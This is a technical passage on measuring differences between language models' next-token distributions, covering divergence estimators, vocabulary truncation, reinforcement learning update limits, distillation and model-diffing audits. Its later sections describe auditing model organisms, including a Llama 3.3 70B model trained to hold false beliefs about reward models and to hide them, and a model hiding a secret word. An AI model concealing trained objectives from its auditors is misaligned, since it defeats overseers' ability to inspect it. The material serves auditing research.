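In reinforcement learning, the choice between tracking ratios and tracking absolute changes in probability affects which updates are limited. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method, stops rewarding an update once the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one leaves a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues argue that this works poorly for large vocabularies. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 falls outside the range because its ratio is 100, though it moves less than 0.1% of the total probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total probability but stays within the range, with a ratio of 0.81.

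They also measured the mismatch between the probabilities that generation and training software computed for the same Qwen3 model. The probability ratios were highly volatile for low-probability tokens, while total variation was stable. Replacing PPO's ratio test with a limit on divergence made training more stable and gave better results than GRPO on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

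The version of their test that needs the least compute measures |p(y) − q(y)| for only the sampled token y. This difference never exceeds the true total variation, but it can be zero even when the probabilities of all the other tokens have changed.

Yao and colleagues found that adding a KL or total variation penalty to the training objective can still work poorly, because the gradients of these penalties also depend on probability ratios. Bounding a measure's value therefore does not guarantee well-behaved updates.

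### Samples and whole texts

An estimate of a bounded divergence can be unbounded. Qi and colleagues write total variation, in our notation, as half the average of |q/p − 1| over tokens drawn from p. Token S from the earlier example has probability 0.0001 under p and 0.2 under q, and the true total variation is 0.20. A thousand draws without S give an estimate of 0.10. If S appears once in those draws, the estimate rises to 1.10, above the maximum of 1.

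A different formula for the same quantity avoids this:

TV(p, q) = the average, over tokens drawn from p, of max(0, 1 − q/p).

Every draw now gives a value between 0 and 1, and the estimate is 0.20 whether S appears once or not at all. This works because total variation can be computed from only the tokens that are more probable under p than under the other model, and sampling from p is likely to produce the tokens that contribute most to the total. At a single position with full access to both models, an exact sum is better than sampling.

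Bounded measures are harder to apply to whole texts. Ko and colleagues note that total variation, unlike KL divergence, does not split into a sum of next-token terms. Bounded measures also approach their maximum as texts grow, and near the maximum, moderate and huge differences get nearly the same value. Suppose the new habit were possible at every position and the positions were independent. The squared Hellinger distance would be 0.005 for one token, 0.993 for a thousand and practically 1 for ten thousand, while KL(p‖q) would grow from 82 nats for a thousand tokens to 820 for ten thousand.

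*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* describes a related problem with skewing whole-text distributions. The weight on p in the mixture grows as a text accumulates tokens that p favours. If λ = 0.1 and a prefix is 1,000 times as probable under p as under q, the effective weight on p at the next token is 0.991, and that token's log ratio can be at most 0.009 nats. Early differences would therefore hide later ones. The solution is to compute the bounded divergence separately at each position, with the same λ throughout, and then average the results or look at where they are largest.

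### Looking for the positions of greatest disagreement

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried the second option. They compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable version and a preview, using prompts from real conversations with chatbots. One model wrote the responses, and both models then processed them. At each position the test computed

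score = KL / (H₁ + H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two next-token distributions and the KL estimate uses the 20 most probable tokens. Dividing by the entropies favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. At the highest-scoring positions, Kempf and colleagues sampled 20 short continuations from each model and asked another language model to describe the differences.

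The method found real disagreements, but most were about formatting. At one position, all 20 continuations from the preview opened a formula with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the stable version used one. At another, the preview always wrote a heading with "##" where the stable version always used bold text. Kempf and colleagues report no behavioural differences from this test that were more interesting than these.

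Two invented positions illustrate how the score itself favours such results. At the first, p gives two heading styles probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and q gives the reverse. At the second, p gives a probability of 0.7 to recommending a risky investment and 0.3 to recommending a safe one, and q again gives the reverse.

| Position | KL(p‖q) | KL divided by entropies | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
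|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading style | 6.89 | 436 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| Investment advice | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.082 | 0.400 |
| Ratio | 20 | 1,571 | 8 | 2.5 |

A bounded measure narrows the gap, but the heading still ranks first under every measure. Formatting rules are nearly deterministic, so changing a rule produces nearly the largest possible disagreement at a position. How much the difference matters depends on what the tokens mean, which none of these measures captures.

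The experiment leaves open whether the test overlooked something important. Two other methods, which compared complete responses, also found mainly formatting and style differences between these releases, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. There may have been little else to find. None of the reported examples of the KL test includes a model with a known hidden trait. The result does show that removing noise from improbable tokens is not enough to bring the most important differences to the top of a list.

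### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

Positions with high divergence can matter a great deal even when the tokens look trivial. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL and DAPO, two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They ran the base model and each trained model on the trained model's answers to AIME problems, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two at every position. They chose it over KL because it is symmetric, extreme values cannot dominate it, and it remains defined when a token has zero probability under one model. Zeros occurred because the main analysis used distributions truncated by top-p sampling with a cut-off of 70%. Checks with the full distributions gave the same overall pattern.

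Divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, although DAPO had no KL penalty to keep it close to the base model. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed its predictions at many more positions.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few changed positions explained the improvement. They generated each answer with one model but took the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

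| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Share of tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| Base model | DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Most of the substituted tokens were plausible, and many looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet they changed the direction of the rest of the answer. Kempf and colleagues used short continuations, which would not reveal such delayed effects.

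Meng and colleagues also examined whether training had promoted tokens from the base model's tail. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave that token a probability below 1% at only about 5% of these positions for DAPO, and at almost none for SimpleRL. They conclude that training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible, but add that the rare promotions may still be important.

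This conclusion applies to large changes in what the model usually writes. Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.693 times total variation, so a value above 0.1 means that at least 14% of the probability moved. A token that rose from one in ten million to one in a thousand could not meet that threshold by itself, and the 70% cut-off would normally have removed it beforehand. The analysis also considered only the trained model's most probable token at each position. It therefore gives good evidence about how reinforcement learning improves mathematics answers, but almost none about changes among improbable tokens.

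## Cutting the vocabulary: thresholds, top-k sums and the leftover mass

Probability weights and bounded divergences keep the whole vocabulary and limit how much improbable tokens can contribute. Truncation removes most of those tokens and compares the models on a short list of probable ones. Researchers truncate to avoid noise, to save memory, or because an API returns only a short list. The result depends on which tokens are on the list and how researchers treat the leftover probability.

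### Rules for choosing tokens

The selection rules come from text generation. Besides top-p, the common ones are top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, and a relative threshold, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. Li and colleagues used a fraction of 0.1 in contrastive decoding. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models* that top-k lacked a precise theory and rested on the intuition that true next-token distributions are sparse, so a model's noisy version needs cutting.

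The table applies the rules to two contexts. The first is the earlier example, in which p gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.0999, and 100,000 tail tokens share the rest equally. In the second, 10,000 words are equally likely.

| Rule | Three-token example | 10,000 equally likely words |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | A, B, C and 17 arbitrary tail tokens | 20 words with 0.2% of the probability |
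| Top-p, 95% | A, B, C | 9,500 words |
| At least 0.1 of the top probability | A, B, C | All 10,000 words |

A fixed k stays the same whatever the shape of the distribution, so it can keep improbable tokens in one context and discard nearly all the plausible ones in another. The relative threshold adapts to the model's confidence. When the expert model gives "orn" a probability of 0.99 after "unic", the cut-off is a tenth of that, 0.099, and no other token can reach it. "Orn" is then the only candidate, so it is selected despite its low log ratio.

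But a fraction of 0.1 is too strict for most audits. In the three-token example, it sets the cut-off at 0.07, which would exclude a new habit with a probability of 1%. Li and colleagues used a much smaller fraction for vocabulary pruning, e⁻¹³, or about 2 in a million. Both thresholds are easy to apply to logits without computing a softmax. A token stays if its logit is within 2.3 of the top logit for a fraction of 0.1, or within 13 for e⁻¹³.

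### What to do with the leftover probability

One option is to drop the excluded tokens and add up the remaining terms of the KL divergence. Another is to renormalize, rescaling the selected tokens' probabilities so that they sum to 1 under each model. A third is to put the leftover probability into a remainder bucket, a single artificial token that stands for all the excluded tokens.

Let a be the total probability of the selected tokens under p, and b their total under q. For a selected token, p(v) = a · p′(v) and q(v) = b · q′(v), where p′ and q′ are the renormalized distributions. Its log ratio is therefore log a/b + log p′(v)/q′(v). The same step works for the excluded tokens, whose totals are 1 − a and 1 − b. Averaging over all tokens drawn from p gives

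KL(p‖q) = a · log a/b + (1 − a) · log (1 − a)/(1 − b) + a · KL(selected) + (1 − a) · KL(excluded),

where KL(selected) and KL(excluded) compare the models within each group after renormalizing.

Dropping the excluded tokens leaves a · log(a/b) + a · KL(selected), while renormalizing leaves only KL(selected). Combining the excluded tokens into one bucket omits only the final term, (1 − a) · KL(excluded), which cannot be negative because it is a probability multiplied by a KL divergence. The bucketed value therefore never exceeds the true KL divergence, whichever tokens one selects.

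Here are the three treatments applied to the same example, where q assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.0999 to A, B and C. The exact divergence is 0.02690 nats.

| Tokens selected | Rest dropped | Renormalized | Remainder bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1079 | 0 | 0.0216 |
| A, B | 0.0268 | 0.0298 | 0.0268 |
| A, B, C | 0.02681 | 0.02682 | 0.02681 |

With all three tokens selected, the bucketed value is about 0.00008 nats below the exact one. The difference is the missing final term, which is the tail probability of 0.0001 multiplied by the divergence of 0.83 nats within the tail. Taking a token out of the bucket never lowers the bucketed value, so it approaches the exact value from below as more tokens are selected.

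The other treatments give no such guarantee. Renormalizing always gives zero when only one token is kept, and in this example it exceeds the true value when two are kept. Dropping every token except A gives four times the true value.

Dropping the excluded tokens can also make the sum negative. Suppose the models start identical, with nearly all the probability on the selected tokens, and 1% of p's probability on those tokens then shifts to excluded ones. The partial sum is 0.99 · log 0.99, or about −0.010 nats. A training penalty based on this sum would reward the model for moving probability to the excluded tokens.

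A lower bound leaves open how large the true divergence could be. *TROLL* (2025), a method for limiting updates in reinforcement learning, derives an upper bound for a truncated distribution that keeps 256 of 151,936 tokens and gives each of the others a fixed probability of 10⁻¹². It assumes that the excluded tokens hold at most 0.001% of the probability and that no probability under q is below about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower limit of a 32-bit floating-point number. The true divergence can then exceed the truncated one by at most 0.00076 nats, so a truncated value of 0.05 guarantees a true value below 0.051. If the excluded tokens held up to 0.1% instead, the possible excess would be 0.08 nats, which is larger than the truncated value itself.

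### Whose top tokens to keep

Truncation can hide a large change if the list of kept tokens comes from the wrong model. In the next table, one token's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, or the reverse, while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Not counting this token, the tokens left off the list hold about 0.1% of the probability in total. All values are estimates of KL(p‖q), in nats.

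| Change from q to p | List taken from | Rest dropped | Renormalized | Bucket | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New habit | q only | −0.010 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.082 |
| New habit | p, or both models | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Lost habit | p only | 0.010 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Lost habit | q, or both models | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A list of the reference model q's most likely tokens omits a token that became likely only after fine-tuning, and a list from the fine-tuned model p omits one that fine-tuning made unlikely. Renormalizing over the listed tokens then removes every trace of the change, because those tokens have the same proportions in both models. Putting the leftover mass in a single bucket retains part of the signal, but it mixes the token that changed with the rest of the tail.

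Taking the union of the two models' lists avoids both failures. The union has at most twice as many tokens, and the bucketed value is still a lower bound because the proof works for any selection of tokens. The union does not change how the divergence weights each token, so an auditor who wants lost habits to stand out still needs KL(q‖p).

### What renormalizing hides

Some studies discard the leftover probability on purpose. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Models trained on 1,920 examples performed up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. To investigate this drop, they took the ten highest logits of each fine-tuned model and the original model's logits for the same ten tokens. They renormalized both sets and computed the KL divergence between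 them.

Their reason was that the original model tends to give high probability to common filler words. On questions the original model could answer well, the divergence fell at first as the training set grew, then rose sharply beyond a threshold, especially when the original model barely knew the training facts. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose.

This measure ignores any shift of probability between the ten tokens and the rest of the vocabulary. If the original model gave those ten tokens 10% of the probability, and the fine-tuned model gave them 99% in the same proportions, the renormalized divergence would be zero, although the true KL(p‖q) would be at least 2.2 nats. Ignoring this shift makes sense if the filler words reflect only the format of the answer and the question is which answer each model prefers. But a list from the fine-tuned model alone can also miss words that fine-tuning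 has nearly eliminated, so the measure is a poor estimate of how much the model has changed overall.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, make the same distinction for training. Their "lenses" are small decoders trained to predict a model's final next-token distribution from its intermediate activations. They point out that a renormalized top-k divergence is a different objective from the full divergence, not a more efficient way to compute it. On GPT-2 Small, using only the top 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and made training 1.59 times as fast. But the full KL divergence at the final layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054 nats, and the method performed poorly on early layers.

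Truncation does not always save time. *JuDi* (2026) compares a large model's predictions with those of a smaller draft model to speed up text generation. It found that full-vocabulary KL ran 1.8 times as fast as the fastest top-k version, because finding the top tokens requires irregular memory access, while the full sum reads the vocabulary in order. The time barely changed with k, which confirms that finding the top tokens was the slow step.

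### Sampling one token from the tail

Instead of ignoring the excluded tokens, one can estimate their contribution. Zhang and Ba sum exactly over the k most probable tokens and draw one extra token z from the rest, in proportion to its probability under p:

estimate = the sum over selected tokens of p · log p/q + (1 − a) · log p(z)/q(z).

This estimate is unbiased for any k. It equals the ordinary k1 estimator when k = 0 and the exact sum when k is the size of the vocabulary. In the three-token example, selecting A, B and C gives either 0.02704 or 0.02675 with equal probability, and these average to the exact value. The standard deviation is about 1,500 times smaller than that of a single k1 draw. Like the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, this method reduces the noise at each position but not the noise from sampling contexts.

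The sampled term may be unnecessary when the list holds most of the probability. In Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiment, with a KL(q‖p) penalty and the top 32 tokens, dropping the term lowered average accuracy only from 42.3% to 42.2%. Their simulations suggest that the sampled term adds noise, so plain truncation can give a more accurate estimate when k is large and the batch is small. As the batch grows, the noise averages out but the truncation bias remains.

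The gradient needs a separate correction. If a developer only adds the two terms for KL(p‖q), the value is right on average, but training also pushes probability from the selected tokens into the tail. Zhang and Ba cancel this push with a term whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not. They also used the push deliberately, as the term for more varied output that eliminated the gap between the two KL directions in their search-engine experiment.

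Pettyjohn and colleagues offer a similar alternative to their renormalized loss. The alternative computes the head exactly, samples the tail with importance weights and normalizes the lens's predictions over the full vocabulary, which gives unbiased gradients.

### The remainder bucket in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often uses a remainder bucket to limit how far each update can move a model. Qi and colleagues propose replacing PPO's ratio test with a divergence test. One version keeps the 20 most probable tokens under the older model that generated the text, adds the sampled token if it is not already among them, and groups the rest into a bucket. A simpler binary version keeps only the sampled token and groups all other tokens into a bucket.

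Both versions performed about equally well on competition mathematics. The binary version is a lower bound at every position, though sometimes a loose one. In the three-token example, it is 0.0216 nats if the sampled token is A, 0.0257 if it is B and zero if it is C. Its average over tokens drawn from p is 0.0203 nats, about three quarters of the exact value.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues write in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) that the software that generates text for training typically exposes at most 20 tokens per position, but that these usually hold more than 99% of the probability. The 99% figure is plausible for reinforcement learning, because between 68% and 85% of the sampled tokens had a probability above 0.99 in the training runs of *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For human-written text, which is less predictable, Garcés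 Arias and colleagues needed an average of 86 tokens to reach even 90%.

Zhou and colleagues also use the short list to determine whether the next update will increase the divergence. The test from Qi and colleagues blocks an update only if the divergence already exceeds a limit and the update would push the model further away. In that test, the direction is determined from the sampled token's probability ratio alone, whereas Zhou and colleagues calculate it from the whole distribution.

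Let μ be the older model that generated the text and p the current one. Raising token i's logit slightly changes KL(μ‖p) at a rate of p(i) − μ(i). An update that rewards the sampled token y raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p(y) and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The divergence therefore changes at the rate

D = p(y) − μ(y) + the sum over all tokens i of p(i) · (μ(i) − p(i)).

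If D is positive, rewarding the token increases the divergence and penalizing it reduces the divergence. PPO's direction test uses only the sign of p(y) − μ(y), not the sum.

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues approximate the part from the n excluded tokens in two ways. Here p_tail and μ_tail are those tokens' total probabilities:

- aggregated tail: p_tail · (μ_tail − p_tail)
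- uniform tail: p_tail · (μ_tail − p_tail) / n

The aggregated formula treats the tail as one token, so it is accurate when a single excluded token holds nearly all the leftover probability. The uniform formula spreads that probability evenly, which makes the tail's contribution almost zero. The two formulas nearly agree when the tail is small. For example, they differ by 0.0002 when the tail holds 1% of the probability under μ and 2% under p.

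The uniform and aggregated formulas can disagree in open-ended contexts. Suppose the tail's share has risen from 30% to 40% and the sampled token's from 6% to 9%, while 19 other listed tokens share the rest equally. The listed tokens contribute 0.031 to D. The uniform formula leaves this value almost unchanged, but the aggregated formula lowers it to −0.009, which would reverse the decision about the update. A bucket can therefore give a valid lower bound on a divergence and still mislead about which way the divergence will move. With a binary bucket, the aggregated formula always gives the same direction as PPO's ratio test, so the extra calculation adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues report that their method, with a longer list, improved training across model sizes and numerical precisions.

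### Pruning the vocabulary during training

Vocabulary pruning goes further and prevents a model from generating excluded tokens. Li and colleagues proposed it to avoid the numerical mismatch between generation and training software, which can be largest in the tail. They show that this mismatch does not average out over the sampled tokens, because a rare token is more likely to be sampled when rounding raises its probability. The generation software therefore tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rare tokens it samples. With random logit errors of 1/16 nat, however, their formula gives a typical overestimate of less than 0.008 nats per token, so these errors would have to accumulate over many rare tokens to matter.

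At each position, both programs keep only tokens with at least e⁻¹³ of the top token's probability and renormalize. Li and colleagues prove that pruning changes the expected reward by at most

maximum reward × length of the text × largest excluded probability at any position.

They call the change negligible because the excluded probability is close to zero in nearly all contexts. For long texts, the bound alone is not enough to show that the change is negligible. With answers of 16,384 tokens, the limit in their experiment, and a maximum reward of 1, the bound stays below 0.01 only if the excluded probability is below 6 in 10 million at every position.

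The experiment trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems. Training without correction soon collapsed, while pruning kept the divergence between the two programs stable. Pruning worked best with masked importance sampling, an existing correction for the mismatch. The model trained with both scored 26.55% higher on AIME 2025 than the best result of the uncorrected run.

Other evidence suggests that rare tokens are not the main cause of instability. Qi and colleagues stabilized an otherwise unrestricted training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by blocking only updates that lowered a sampled token's probability by at least 0.5 after a poor answer. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and none involved rare tokens, since a token's probability must start at 0.5 or higher to fall that far. Loosening PPO's limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training more efficient, while capping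 large importance weights, which mainly affects rare tokens, made it less stable.

The comparison of corrections in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also suggests that removing the extreme tail leaves other causes of instability in place. One correction mostly capped tokens with low probability in the generation software. Another removed tokens to which one program gave a probability near 1 and the other did not, and the share it removed grew to 2.1% late in training. These results don't rule out pruning at e⁻¹³, which keeps almost all of the tokens with probabilities below 10% that Qi and colleagues found useful.

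### Evidence for the tail from distillation

Distillation gives the best evidence against ignoring the tokens outside a short list. In the decomposition of KL(p‖q), the difference within the excluded group has a weight of only 1 − a, so training does little to make the student model match it. *Don't Ignore the Tail* (Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin, 2026) increases that weight. It keeps the bucketed divergence for the teacher's top K tokens and multiplies the tail term by β divided by the average excluded probability in the text. If that average is 0.2 and β is 2, the tail term counts ten times as much as in ordinary KL.

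These are average scores on eight benchmarks with K = 10:

| Teacher and student | Ordinary KL | Tail-weighted KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 to 1.2 billion parameters | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 to 0.5 billion | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| Phi-2, 2.8 to 1.1 billion | 49.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 to 1.2 billion | 44.9 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 to 2 billion | 45.8 | 47.0 |

Students trained this way even had a lower ordinary KL divergence on new text than students trained to minimize that divergence directly. Calibration improved in all three pairs for which Dasgupta and colleagues report it. A later version of *Don't Ignore the Tail* reports especially large gains in mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter model rivalled the best systems built on the same base model.

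The tail in these experiments includes every token after the tenth most probable, so it is much broader than the far tail that distorts model comparisons. In ordinary text, many of those tokens are plausible. The teacher's top choice differed from the actual next token 39% to 46% of the time. Within the tail, the loss still weights each token by its probability under the teacher, so a token with a probability of one in a billion has almost no influence. The results therefore support learning from moderately probable tokens, but they don't show that extremely improbable ones carry useful information.

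Developers can save a teacher's probabilities once and reuse them, but storing the full vocabulary takes a great deal of space. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that saving only the top-k probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, which leads to worse performance and calibration. If the cache contained only A and B, renormalized, the student would learn probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22 for them and zero for C, although C has a probability of about 10% under the teacher.

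They fix this by saving a random sample of tokens with importance weights. If the sample follows the teacher's probabilities, C will make up about 10% of it on average, and tail tokens will appear rarely but in the right proportions. Each stored target is noisy, but the targets and the resulting gradients are correct on average.

### Comparing models through short API lists

An auditor with API access usually cannot choose where to truncate. Suppose each of two models' APIs returns the model's 20 most probable tokens with their log probabilities. The lists may not match, so the auditor may not know both probabilities for every listed token. One solution is to keep only the tokens on both lists and put all other tokens in a single bucket, which gives a lower bound on the KL divergence at that position.

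A token that appears on only one list still gives a bound on its log ratio. If p gives the token a probability of 0.01 and the last token on q's list has a probability of 0.0001, then q gives the missing token at most 0.0001, so the log ratio is at least 4.6 nats. If an API reports only the token it generated, the auditor can still make a binary comparison, as long as the other model can score the same token.

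Short lists cannot bound KL(p‖q) from above, because q might give an unlisted token an arbitrarily small probability. They do give both lower and upper bounds on total variation. If the tokens outside the shared list hold 2% of the probability under p and 1% under q, they add between 0.005 and 0.015 to total variation. The width of this range always equals the smaller of the two leftover probabilities.

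Neither bound identifies a rare token that has become more common. If its probability rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, the leftover probability changes by about 0.00001 and the token remains off both lists. To find it, you would need access to more of the distribution or prompts that make the token much more likely.

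## When shifts among improbable tokens reveal what a model was trained on

Truncation and probability weighting both discard changes to tokens that stay improbable, but in some audits those changes are the best available evidence of what the model was trained on. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can raise the logits of related words in nearly every context, even where those words remain far too unlikely for the model to write. One such shift could be noise, but noise is unlikely to produce the same shift in thousands of unrelated contexts.

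Kocher and colleagues measured the effect in a version of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes. They ran it and the original model on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts, giving 30,000 contexts. The fine-tuned model gave "cake" a higher logit than the original did in 29,862 of them, with an average rise of 2.94. The logit for "applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, rose in 20,179, by an average of 0.67.

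A rise of 2.94 in a token's logit makes it about 19 times as probable, relative to a token whose logit did not change. If the probability of "cake" started at 1 in 10 million in some context, it would rise to about 1 in 530,000. If we sampled one next token from each model in each of 30,000 such contexts, we would probably never see "cake", and the shift would add less than 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence at each position.

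A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the hidden state in every context, and w(v) is token v's row in the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, then

change in ℓ(v) = w(v) · δ.

The change does not depend on how probable a token is, so related tokens rise by the same amount in the head and the tail. In practice the shift varies with context, but the tail can still contain the same information as the head, spread over many more tokens.

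### Diff Mining step by step

Diff Mining turns this effect into a search that needs no guess about the subject of the fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on a reference corpus, such as random web pages, and compute ℓp(v) − ℓq(v) for every token in every context.
2. In each context, keep the K tokens with the largest differences.
3. Count how many contexts each token was kept in.
4. Rank the tokens by this count and read the top of the list.

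The usual settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and K = 100. Step 2 uses unweighted differences, so in any single context it can pick out the same sort of nonsense tokens as a ranking by log ratio. The count in step 3 removes many of them. If noise made the ranking of a 152,000-token vocabulary random, a given token would be in the top 100 in about 20 of the 30,000 contexts, and the highest count for any token would be about 43. By comparison, a token kept in 10% of contexts has a count of 3,000.

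The constant c can make a logit difference positive even when the token has not become more probable, so the figure of 20,179 for "Applied" does not show a real preference merely by exceeding half of the contexts.

The next table uses four invented tokens and 30 contexts to show why mean and median differences might have given Kocher and colleagues noisy or null results. To be among the K largest, a token needs a rise of at least 10 in the first context and 2 in each of the others.

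| Change in the token's logit | Mean | Median | Share of contexts in the top K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2.5 everywhere | 2.50 | 2.50 | 97% |
| Rises by 25 in the first context and 1.9 elsewhere | 2.67 | 1.90 | 3% |
| Rises by 4 in four later contexts and 0 elsewhere | 0.53 | 0 | 13% |
| Rises by 0.67 everywhere | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0% |

The mean ranks the second token highest because of a single extreme context. Such contexts are plausible, since Kocher and colleagues found that the size of the largest differences often depends strongly on the position in the text. The median is barely affected by the extreme value, but it doesn't reflect the rise in the third token's logit, which occurs in only a minority of contexts. Both the mean and the median rank the third token below the fourth, whose small, uniform rise may mean nothing. Counting gives each context the same K votes, however large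 its differences are, and a token can rank high without rising in most contexts.

Results were strong for every K from 100 to 5,000, the largest value tested, and worse when K was very small. About ten positions per text and a few hundred texts were enough. These tests all used one model, trained on cake-baking documents and half as much ordinary web text.

### What the token lists contained

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model from an auditing game, an exercise in which researchers look for a model's hidden objectives. Its developers had trained it to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Diff Mining, run on ordinary web text, found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

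| Token | Share of contexts | Related false belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | The common theme of all 52 |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalize nullable types in Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | They prefer answers that give an element's atomic number |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place |

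The reference corpus affected which beliefs appeared. Multilingual text revealed colour words in several languages, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only one corpus may therefore miss traces that another would show.

A token gives the subject of a belief but not its content. Someone who saw "Kotlin" on the list would know to ask about Kotlin, but not that the belief concerned nullable types. Some of the hits, such as "tech", "math" and "population", are also common words that could match one of 52 varied beliefs by chance. Matching a list from an unrelated model against the same beliefs would show how many hits to expect by chance.

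The method also worked when training had hidden or suppressed the relevant words. One model had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences that never mentioned them, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another had been trained to play a guessing game without using the secret word, "smile". Its list included "selfies" and "photographs".

When a model has learned several subjects, a single list of tokens mixes them. Kocher and colleagues separated them with non-negative matrix factorization, a standard way of finding topics in documents. They filled a table with the largest positive differences, using one row per context and one column per token. The method approximates this table as a combination of a few token lists. For a model trained on false claims about both cakes and code comments, one list was about baking and another mostly about code. A third was almost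 entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

### Junk tokens and other limits

The lists still contain a lot of junk. About a third of the top 52 tokens for the 70B model are digits, common words such as "for" and "with", or the string "XYZ". The list from mathematics problems includes ".scalamwamba" and "addCriterion". For the cat-loving model, ";base" ranks second, between "cats" and "cat". Some of these may be under-trained tokens that fine-tuning moved together, and counting cannot remove such tokens. Adding web text to the fine-tuning data often also promoted pornographic words, which may come from the web text.

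GPT-5 mini judged which tokens were relevant, after a filter had removed common words. It had a detailed description of the fine-tuning data, which a real auditor would not have. Kocher and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which an agent based on GPT-5 questioned both models to work out what the fine-tuning data was about. The agent did better with the token list than without it. Another language model graded its answers, so this test also depends on automated judgement.

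The evidence covers several model families and training methods, but much of it consists of individual lists. The systematic comparison with an earlier method used only Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the cake documents. In its basic form, Diff Mining requires the full logits of two models with the same tokenizer, and the short lists from APIs do not provide full logits.

### The Activation Difference Lens

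The earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), looks for the same traces inside the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts. They subtracted the original's middle-layer hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five positions. They then converted the average difference into a list of tokens. They also scaled it up and added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model wrote, and the resulting text resembled the fine-tuning data.

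ADL was tested on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. These included models with false beliefs, models trained on harmful advice and models hiding a secret word. An agent with the ADL results and five chances to question the models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent without ADL, even with fifty chances.

These results also raise doubts about the model organisms. Minder and colleagues argue that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely all the time. To test this, they took the direction of the average difference between the two models' hidden states and replaced the fine-tuned model's value along it with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. On ordinary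 web text it fell in two of them, as expected if they had overfitted. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it rose slightly, but replacing unrelated directions in that model had a similar effect.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten on the chosen subject made a large difference, and when the amounts were equal, ADL no longer helped the agent much. Some of the diluted models had also learned the false facts less well, which partly explains their weaker traces. Broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces. Success on narrowly trained model organisms is therefore weak evidence that a method would find an unintended behaviour in a commercial model trained on many kinds of data.

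Diff Mining partly answers this objection. It found more relevant tokens than ADL at every level of dilution, including in models trained on twice as much web text as cake text, and its agent also scored higher. ADL averages the differences at each position, so a weak or variable signal can disappear. But the diluted models were still trained on thousands of documents about one subject. If developers introduced a behaviour by accident, through a few bad examples on scattered subjects, it might not make any shared set of words more probable.

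### Amplifying the difference

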